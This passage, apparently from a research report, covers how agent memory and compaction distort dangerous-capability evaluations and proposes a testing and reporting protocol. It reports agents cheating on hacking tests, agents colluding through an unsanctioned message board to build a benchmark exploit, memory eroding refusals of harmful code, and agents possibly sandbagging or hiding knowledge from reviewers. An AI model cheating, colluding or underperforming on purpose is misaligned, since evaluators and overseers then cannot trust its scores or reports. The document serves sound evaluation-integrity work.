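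Shared notes can spread a shortcut after one agent finds it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, cheating rates in AISI's hacking tests ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Suppose attempts are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding a shortcut, so the shortcut affects an average of 10 per cent of them. If the agent instead writes the shortcut in notes that every later attempt reads, the average rises to 41 per cent over a series of ten attempts.

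Something similar happened during the break-ins at Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments shared an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the ExploitGym hacking test.

The usual remedy is to read the transcripts, as NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends. Under Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, organisers now require a full record of every successful attempt and give no credit if the agent found the solution on the internet. But when attempts share memory, one transcript may not be enough. If an agent saves a shortcut it found on attempt three, attempt four may look like quick, competent work. DebugML's *Agentic safety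 testing* describes a tool that searches large collections of transcripts together, because judges that read them one at a time miss failures that only show up across several. Reviewers of attempts that share memory therefore need the notes file as it stood before each attempt, along with the transcripts that produced it.

### Memory tuned to the test tasks

When an evaluator tries many memory designs and reports the best score, luck can account for much of the apparent gain. Suppose ten designs all have a true success rate of 20 per cent, and the evaluator gives each one 40 independent attempts. The best of the ten will score about 30 per cent on average. Reporting that score makes the memory system appear to have raised performance by half, even though the choice of design made no difference.

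Tuning can also produce a real improvement that doesn't carry over to other tasks. A summary prompt that asks for "open ports and passwords" may work well in network attacks, but it could lead the agent to drop details it needs in a task about a flaw in a single program.

METR recommends comparing an agent's scores on the development and test tasks. A much higher development score suggests overfitting, especially if the agent also fails in different ways on the two sets. In that case, METR recommends also testing a less specialised agent, because the tuning may have lowered performance on the test tasks. An overfitted memory system can therefore produce scores that overstate an agent's ability on the tasks used to design the system and understate it on other tasks.

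### Lost and distorted facts

A poor summary usually lowers the score. Information losses compound if the scaffold rewrites the whole record at every compaction. Salle and colleagues counted about 15 rewrites in some of their runs. If each rewrite has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a particular password, the password has a 46 per cent chance of surviving all 15. If an attack depends on five such details, the agent has only a 2 per cent chance of keeping them all, assuming the losses are independent. The agent might find some of the lost details again, but that uses up its budget.

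Summaries can also introduce false information. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an office assistant. One email offered an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another offered a colleague £25,000. The memory system condensed them to "Severance payments of £15K-£25K for European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. In a hacking test, a summary that merged facts about two computers could lead the agent to try to exploit a weakness that doesn't exist.

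Stored facts can also go out of date. In another of their examples, an assistant used an old postcode from memory even though the current email thread corrected it. An agent attacking a live network could make the same mistake with a password that somebody has since changed.

Evaluators can find these errors by reading what failed agents did just after each compaction. Typical signs are that the agent repeats a search that already succeeded or tries to guess a password that is in the log. The evaluator can then copy the run, restore the missing fact and let the copy continue. If the copy succeeds, the summary probably caused the failure. This rerun is for diagnosis and shouldn't count towards the score.

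Sometimes the memory system isn't working. In Son and colleagues' early experiments, the system saved its reasoning but nothing ever read it, so the runs "with memory" were the same as the runs without it. They recommend counting how often each component runs and printing the count with the results. Another of their comparisons appeared to show a gain of 37 percentage points from memory, but they had fixed a fault in the program that reads the model's answers only for the runs with memory. When both conditions used the same program, the gain was 1 point.

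Even a working memory system may have nothing useful to retrieve. After the corrections, Son and colleagues measured a gain of 1.5 points across eight comparisons, too small to distinguish from zero. But each question came with its own evidence and was largely unrelated to the others, and the store could return a record for only 24 per cent of the questions. Such a result is therefore weak evidence about whether memory would help an agent that has to remember one network for several days.

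### State that reviewers cannot read

All of these checks require someone to read the memory, and reviewers can't read reasoning or compaction items that a developer has encrypted. Suppose an agent finds a password on turn 30, the developer's service compacts the record on turn 50, and the agent starts guessing passwords on turn 80. The compaction may have dropped the password, or the agent may still have it but have decided it was useless. An agent that was deliberately doing badly could also produce the same transcript.

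This matters most when an agent fails, because an outside reviewer checking the evaluator's explanation against the transcript will find that several explanations fit. A success is easier to interpret if the agent's memory held nothing from outside the attempt, because the agent did complete the task.

Nobody outside the developer can search an encrypted item for the test questions, so the evaluator has to control where it came from by starting every attempt without saved state and logging each item the scaffold passes on. The evaluator can also copy a run just after compaction, ask the copy to list the computers, passwords and failed approaches it remembers, and compare the list with the log. Gaps in the list suggest lost information, though a model could also leave things out to hide what it knows. A developer may be able to read its own model's state, and could let an outside reviewer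 read it too.

### Does memory change what a model is willing to do?

Capability tests often record a refusal as a failure. In AISI's transcript study, one model used the tool for submitting flags 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to decline the task. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted.

Memory can change a model's score without changing its skill if it changes how often the model refuses tasks. Suppose an agent solves half of the tasks it attempts. Without notes it refuses 40 per cent of tasks and scores 30 per cent. With notes it refuses 10 per cent and scores 45 per cent, so the notes appear to add 15 points of ability. METR treats refusals as spurious failures, and one remedy it permits is counting those runs as successes. The scores would then be 70 per cent without notes and 55 per cent with them, so the notes would appear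 to reduce ability. Removing the refusals and rerunning the tasks is the better remedy.

Stored material can make an agent more willing to carry out harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix ordinary software bugs and distil strategies from its work. They then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate was 99.4 per cent without the strategies and 54.4 per cent with them, and the share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the success rates might conclude that the memory had taught the agent to write harmful code, when much of the change was in its willingness to try.

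The length of a model's context may alone be enough to change how often it refuses harmful requests. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to such requests. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to about 10 per cent according to the abstract, or to half its original level according to the results section. At that length Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so the lower refusal rate didn't make it more dangerous. These are older models, but notes lengthen the context and compaction shortens it, so either could affect refusals.

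A May 2026 study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues is the most direct test of how memory affects conduct. They gave each AI office assistant one of eight memory designs and let it build up memory from thousands of harmless messages. At regular intervals, they sent each assistant the same 40 test messages and ran the same model on them without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced if the response with memory was unsafe, the response without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from the stored memory. Most violations involved leaking private information or making commitments the assistant had no authority to make.

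The rate generally rose as memory accumulated. On the two sets of invented messages, it reached 30 to 50 per cent for designs that search widely through old material, but stayed around 10 to 20 per cent for a design that favours recent messages. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text. On real emails from the energy company Enron, the rates were about 5 to 15 per cent.

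These figures overstate how often such violations would happen in practice, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose test messages that had already caused problems for at least one design, and the AI judge was too strict. In an audit of 855 pairs of responses, a human annotator agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge labelled memory-induced. The definition also leaves out cases in which memory made a response safer. The annotator's own labels account for those cases. The annotator judged 177 of the responses with memory unsafe (21 per cent), compared with 83 of those without it (10 per cent). Memory therefore seems to have made responses to these messages less safe, though the study didn't measure dangerous abilities or refusals of harmful tasks.

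A second study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, March 2026), covers scaffolds more broadly. It scored 60,112 answers from six models. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds: a ReAct loop; a set-up in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer; and "map-reduce", which splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and then combines the answers.

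| Change from answering directly, in percentage points | Overall safety score | Resistance to sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 | Resistance to sycophancy, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Second copy as critic | −0.8 | +1.2 | +4.6 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | −16.8 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user's stated opinion. The first two scaffolds made almost no difference overall. Map-reduce lowered the overall score. On sycophancy, however, it sharply raised one model's score and sharply lowered another's, while the average change across all the models tested was only 0.4 points.

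Much of the damage from map-reduce came from missing answer options. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the step that split them up usually dropped the options. When Gringras restored them for a sample of 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the loss, while Llama 4 recovered none. A summary that drops part of the instructions could distort a safety score in the same way.

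Gringras measured bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, and none of the scaffolds searched a store of past work, so the results don't show how memory affects hacking or biological tests. The refusal results are the most relevant here. Under map-reduce, the share of unsafe requests that Llama 4 refused fell from 94.4 to 83.2 per cent, and the share of safe requests that GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fell from 57.1 to 37.1 per cent.

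Evaluators who report refusals separately also need a reliable way to recognise them. Gringras first used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases, then switched to an AI judge. Relying on the program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings, partly because it misclassified the long answers that scaffolds tend to produce.

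## How should a test with and without memory be run and reported?

Evaluators who disagree about whether memory is fair elicitation or creates a different system could still agree to run the same model on the same tasks under several memory conditions, publish every result, and use each result only for the claim it supports. METR, AISI and academic researchers already follow most of the steps below, but not together. The proposal is to combine them and apply them to memory in dangerous capability tests.

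### State the claim, then choose the conditions

A usable claim names the attacker, the budget, the task and the threshold. For example: "A criminal spending $10 per attempt would break into a network like this one less than 20 per cent of the time." McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Three memory conditions cover most claims:

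| Condition | What the agent has | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Window only | The plain record of its run, which ends when the window is full | Claims about what the model can do before its window fills |
| Within-run memory | Compaction and a notes file that starts blank | Claims about the model working alone on a long task, or about users with ordinary tools |
| Realistic attacker memory | The same, plus any library or practice notes the named attacker could get | Claims about that attacker |

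If the claim concerns a developer's own agents, the third condition should copy the memory those agents have at work.

The second condition adds both compaction and notes, so it can't show which of them helped. That is enough for a risk decision, but an evaluator who wants to know the cause can add a condition with compaction alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises that changing one component at a time is usually enough, although only an experiment that varies the components in combination can measure how they interact.

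### Tune, then freeze the design

METR already tunes agents on separate development tasks, and the AI Security Institute's protocol also calls for a pilot study and an appropriate baseline. One proposal that goes further is to spend equal effort tuning each condition. If the evaluator spends two weeks on the summary prompt and no time improving the window-only agent, the difference in results will partly reflect the extra tuning.

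The evaluator then writes down the prompts, compaction settings, token budget, number of attempts and analysis method before running the final test. Some academic researchers already do this. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, put their hypotheses about agent memory in a public repository before their experiments. A public plan is useful even when the researcher departs from it, because readers can judge how much the departures matter. Starace, for example, lists the unequal tools and switched-off reasoning in the scaffold comparison as departures from the plan.

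A developer that doesn't want to publish its plan for a weapons test could give a dated copy to a government institute before the test. The institute could then confirm afterwards whether the developer followed the plan.

### Keep everything else equal

The model version, safeguards, task instructions, scoring and other tools should be the same in every condition. Equal token budgets are harder to arrange. With a budget of 50 million tokens, the window-only agent from the earlier example fills its window and stops after 5.1 million, while the agent with compaction can use the whole budget. This comparison shows what an attacker would lose by leaving compaction off, but the agent with compaction may have done better because it used nearly ten times as many tokens.

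A second comparison tests whether the gain comes from using more tokens. The window-only agent restarts from scratch after each failure until it has also used 50 million tokens, enough for nine full attempts and most of a tenth. If one long run with memory still succeeds more often than this series, the extra tokens can't explain the gain. Tokens the agent uses to write and read its memory should count towards the budget. Mishra and Mishra measured the cost of every memory operation in this way, and their 23,440 short test sessions cost only $42.57 in total.

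To keep attempts independent, the evaluator has to wipe the notes, search index and saved reasoning, and also reset the test environment. Mishra and Mishra found that changes left in the environment could make an agent appear to succeed. In their customer-service tasks, a customer agreed a refund amount in one session and told the agent not to pay it yet, then asked for the payment in a later session without repeating the amount. In early trials, some agents paid the refund immediately, so the later session already looked like a success when it began. Mishra and Mishra then counted a success only if the agent completed the task during the session under test. After this change, agents without memory never succeeded on tasks that depended on an earlier session.

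To test whether experience carries over to new tasks, an evaluator can let the agent fill its memory on one set of tasks and then test the agent on another. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) let an agent write memories during 100 household tasks in a simulator, then tested it on 50 new tasks while it could read the memories but not add to them. Because the memory stays the same during the test, the order of the 50 tasks doesn't affect the result.

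### Check whether the agent used its memory

If a test finds no difference with and without memory, the memory may have held nothing useful, or the agent may have ignored it. In Mishra and Mishra's hardest tasks, a search brought the correct, up-to-date fact into the agent's context 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times. A program judged whether the agent had acted on the fact by looking for the remembered value in its tool calls. A human reviewer agreed with the program in 93 of 100 cases. In the other seven, the program had missed a use of memory, so the count probably slightly overstates how often agents ignored their memories.

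Reviewers of a hacking test can similarly check whether the context window filled during each run, whether the summary or notes contained the fact the agent needed, and whether the agent read it and acted on it.

Tasks that never fill the context window will dilute any effect of compaction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends restricting the main comparison to tasks where the memory had a real chance to supply something relevant. The evaluator should use the pilot study to choose those tasks. Selecting only the runs that filled the window afterwards would leave out many of the successes, because an agent that solves a task quickly never fills it. A risk decision that covers all the tasks still needs the results from all of them.

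### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time without memory, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 45 per cent. The usual standard is 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if memory makes no difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks. For independent attempts it reduces to:

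*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160

The first bracket contains the standard values for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 80 per cent power. The second is the random variation in the two success rates, and the denominator is the square of the difference between them. The two conditions together need about 320 runs, which would cost $3,200 at $10 a run, or about $54,000 at the $168 median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. Small effects are much more expensive to detect, and a rise from 30 to 35 per cent would take about 1,400 runs per condition.

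A paired design can reduce these numbers. Each task appears in both conditions, and the evaluator compares the two results task by task. Suppose 80 tasks give these results, with one attempt per task in each condition:

| | Solved with memory | Failed with memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved without memory** | 20 | 4 |
| **Failed without memory** | 16 | 40 |

The success rates are again 30 and 45 per cent. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0 to 30 points, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance. With pairing, the 60 tasks that had the same result in both conditions don't add noise. Of the other 20, the agent solved 16 only with memory and 4 only without it. If memory made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.2 per cent of the time, and the interval narrows to between 5 and 25 points.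 In this example, pairing halves the number of runs needed for 80 per cent power. It saves fewer runs when success on a task in one condition only weakly predicts success in the other. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can estimate the number of runs needed for different strengths of this relationship.

**Repeated attempts.** Running the same task again tells the evaluator more about that task but nothing about how much memory would help on other tasks. Miller's formula separates these two sources of error. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each task in each condition, the variance of the measured gain is:

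(variation between tasks in the true gain + random variation between attempts / *K*) / *n*

Suppose the variance is 0.06 between tasks and 0.17 between attempts at the same task, which roughly matches the table above. One attempt at each of 80 tasks gives a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. Ten attempts at each of eight tasks also takes 80 attempts, but gives a standard error of 9.8 points. Even unlimited attempts at those eight tasks would only reduce it to 8.7 points.

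An evaluator who treats repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks will report too much certainty. Miller found that accounting for related questions more than tripled the standard error on one reading test. But if the claim is only about a single target, such as whether a model can break into one particular network, each independent attempt on that target counts as a separate observation.

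**Claims of no difference.** A small test can easily miss a real gain, so failing to detect one doesn't show that there is none. To claim that memory made no difference, an evaluator should decide beforehand how small a gain would be negligible, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance. It also compares two samples of the same model, where the true difference is zero. Evaluators can adapt this check to memory by running one condition twice under different labels. A large gap between the two runs would mean the test is faulty or noisier than expected.

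### Base the risk decision on the strongest realistic condition

Suppose the success rates are 12 per cent with the window only, 24 per cent with within-run memory and 35 per cent with an expert library, and the threshold for stronger safeguards is 20 per cent. The evaluator should publish all three, much as ARC Prize publishes two scores for the same model. If the claim is about ordinary criminals, the 24 per cent result applies and the model is over the threshold. The 35 per cent result counts only if the claim covers attackers who could get the library. The 12 per cent result can still appear in a comparison of models, but it can't justify weaker safeguards.

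Luck inflates the highest of several scores, including the score of the best of many memory designs. With three equally good conditions and 160 attempts at each, the error would average less than 3 points. It is also a cautious error, since it overstates what the agent can do. Running the highest-scoring condition again and using only the new results would remove it.

The evaluator may also need far fewer runs to make the decision than to compare results with and without memory. If an agent with the strongest realistic memory fails 14 independent attempts in a row, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 20 per cent. At $10 a run, those attempts would cost $140.

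In its 2024 protocol, METR proposes that if the confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluator should either rerun the tasks until the interval lies below it, correcting for repeated checking, or treat the model as above the threshold. A developer therefore gains nothing by running too few tests.

### Is the procedure too expensive?

Testing several conditions multiplies the cost, and the longest tasks cost the most. But METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, so a $3,200 comparison would be a minor expense. A $54,000 comparison on every large network would be harder to justify.

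A small screening run can show whether the full comparison is worthwhile. The evaluator runs the agent ten times with within-run memory and counts how many runs fill the context window. If none do, probably no more than about a quarter of all runs would, so compaction can have only a limited effect. If several do, the full test is more likely to be informative. The ten runs may also reveal a danger directly, because an agent with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

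Adaptive stopping saves money by ending the test once the answer is clear. The evaluator must choose the stopping rule in advance, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If memory has no effect, an evaluator who checks at ten equally spaced points and stops as soon as the difference passes the usual 5 per cent test will still report an effect about 19 per cent of the time. A valid rule sets a stricter standard at each check. With one check halfway and one at the end, a common rule requires a result at either check that chance would produce less than 2.9 per cent of the time. If the evaluator had planned 160 paired tasks and obtained the results in the table above after 80, the test could stop there and save $1,600.

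*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a more flexible tool that AISI has built for its Inspect framework. The tool keeps sampling until the plausible range for a score is narrow enough, or until more data barely narrows it. In nine trials on question-answering and writing tasks, it would have cut 57 to 97 per cent of the planned attempts, and the scores changed by an average of only 0.6 percentage points. When the measured success rate is below 1 per cent, the tool treats the range as five times wider, so it keeps sampling in case there are rare successes. This is useful for testing dangerous abilities, where one success can matter more than many failures.

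The savings would probably be smaller in a memory test. Success rates near 50 per cent need the most attempts to estimate precisely, and the tool's default target is a range 5 points wide. Reaching that target for a success rate of 45 per cent would take about 1,900 independent attempts, far more than the 160 in the original plan. An evaluator would have to accept a wider range or use a rule designed for comparing two conditions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make tests cheaper, warns that close comparisons may need almost the full set of tasks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the stopping point can vary between repetitions of a test, which makes results harder to reproduce.

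### What about the designs nobody tried?

There are unlimited possible memory systems, and their details can change the result. Mishra and Mishra first tested a crude summary that just cut off old text, and agents using it never succeeded on customer-service tasks where a fact had changed. When a model wrote the summaries instead, the agents always succeeded. An evaluator who had tried only the first version might have concluded that summaries don't work. More memory wasn't always better. When agents with a store of current facts could also search old records, they succeeded less often on tasks with changed facts, because the search returned outdated information.

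Evaluators can try a few memory designs on development tasks, report how many they tried, and limit the claim to attackers with similar skill. These steps don't account for memory methods that someone invents after the test. A safety margin allows for those by lowering the score at which the developer has to act.

METR proposes adjusting a model's score for later improvements in elicitation before comparing it with the threshold, but developers rarely explain how they do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's plan to test more often, or change its alert threshold, if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. It gives that framework a score of 25 per cent for describing how it allows for such improvements, and requests details of the enhancements and forecasts the buffer is based on.

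A developer can estimate a margin by testing an older model twice, once with the best memory tools from a year ago and once with today's. Suppose the model's success rate rises from 20 to 32 per cent, a gain of 12 points in a year. If the developer will retest its new model in six months, it might add half that gain, 6 points, to the new model's score. A score of 15 per cent would then count as 21 per cent, just over a threshold of 20.

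A calculation using odds gives a different answer. The older model's odds of success rose from 0.25 to 0.47 in a year, a factor of about 1.9, or about 1.4 over six months. Applying that factor to the new model gives 19.5 per cent, just under the threshold. The decision depends on which method is right, and the data don't show which one is.

Past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones. A newer model trained to use memory could gain more from the next tool than the older model did, and progress can come in jumps, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. Eli and Joel, working for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to forecast gains from tools, scaffolds and further training. They called their estimates very rough and concluded that the existing data were insufficient, partly because nobody knew how well different improvements combine. They recommended measuring the gains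 directly on tests relevant to dangerous abilities.

A test with nearly perfect recall could help set the margin. In this test, a helper with access to the full log restores any fact the agent found and then lost. If the agent still fails, a better record of its own run probably wouldn't have been enough. If it succeeds much more often with this help, the margin should be large. The result may overstate what a future memory tool could do, because the helper inevitably hints at which facts matter. It could also understate this, since a future model might make better use of the same facts.

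Any margin should therefore be reported with the method used to estimate it, a range and an expiry date. Developers need a larger margin for a model whose weights they have released, because they can't withdraw it.

### Publishing results without helping attackers

If an evaluator finds that a particular notes template raises hacking success from 30 to 45 per cent, publishing the template would help attackers. STREAM proposes leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body. The public report can still describe the kind of memory, who wrote it and how much it helped. Attackers could infer from the size of the gain that memory is worth some effort, but they already use notes and compaction, so this reveals little.

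Current reporting falls well short of this. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 academic papers that tested language models and obtained the full text of 4,766. Of the settings they looked for, the prompting method was disclosed most often (71.9 per cent) and whether the model had tools least often (5.6 per cent of papers on models that could use them). Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2 per cent, disclosed every setting that applied. That share rose from 0.6 per cent for papers from 2023 to 3.0 per cent for those from early 2026.

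An AI model extracted these details from the papers, so individual classifications may be wrong. The audit covers research in fields such as medicine, law and education. It doesn't measure the quality of developers' safety reports, and it didn't check for memory as a separate setting. Gringras and Salahshoor's proposed checklist of 13 items includes retrieval, scaffolding and the number of runs, but a paper could describe all three without explaining what happened when the context window filled. STREAM covers scaffolds, token limits, uncertainty and results under alternative conditions, but has no separate item for memory either.

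The following checklist, a proposal that draws on both, would fill that gap:

- **Claim:** the ability, threshold and attacker or deployed agent that the test concerns.
- **Full window:** the size of the window, what happened when it filled, who wrote any summaries and whether earlier reasoning survived.
- **Stored material:** what the memory contained at the start, who wrote it and whether anything carried over between attempts.
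- **Budget:** the token limit, how the evaluator counted tokens and whether memory operations were included.
- **Preparation:** the development tasks, the number of memory designs tried, the choices fixed in advance and any later changes.
- **Sample:** the number of tasks, the attempts at each task and the stopping rule.
- **Results:** the success rate and uncertainty for every condition, the paired difference, and refusals as a separate figure.
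- **Use of memory:** how many runs filled the window, and how often the agent read and acted on what it had stored.
- **Decision:** the condition behind the risk decision, the safety margin and the date by which the developer will retest.
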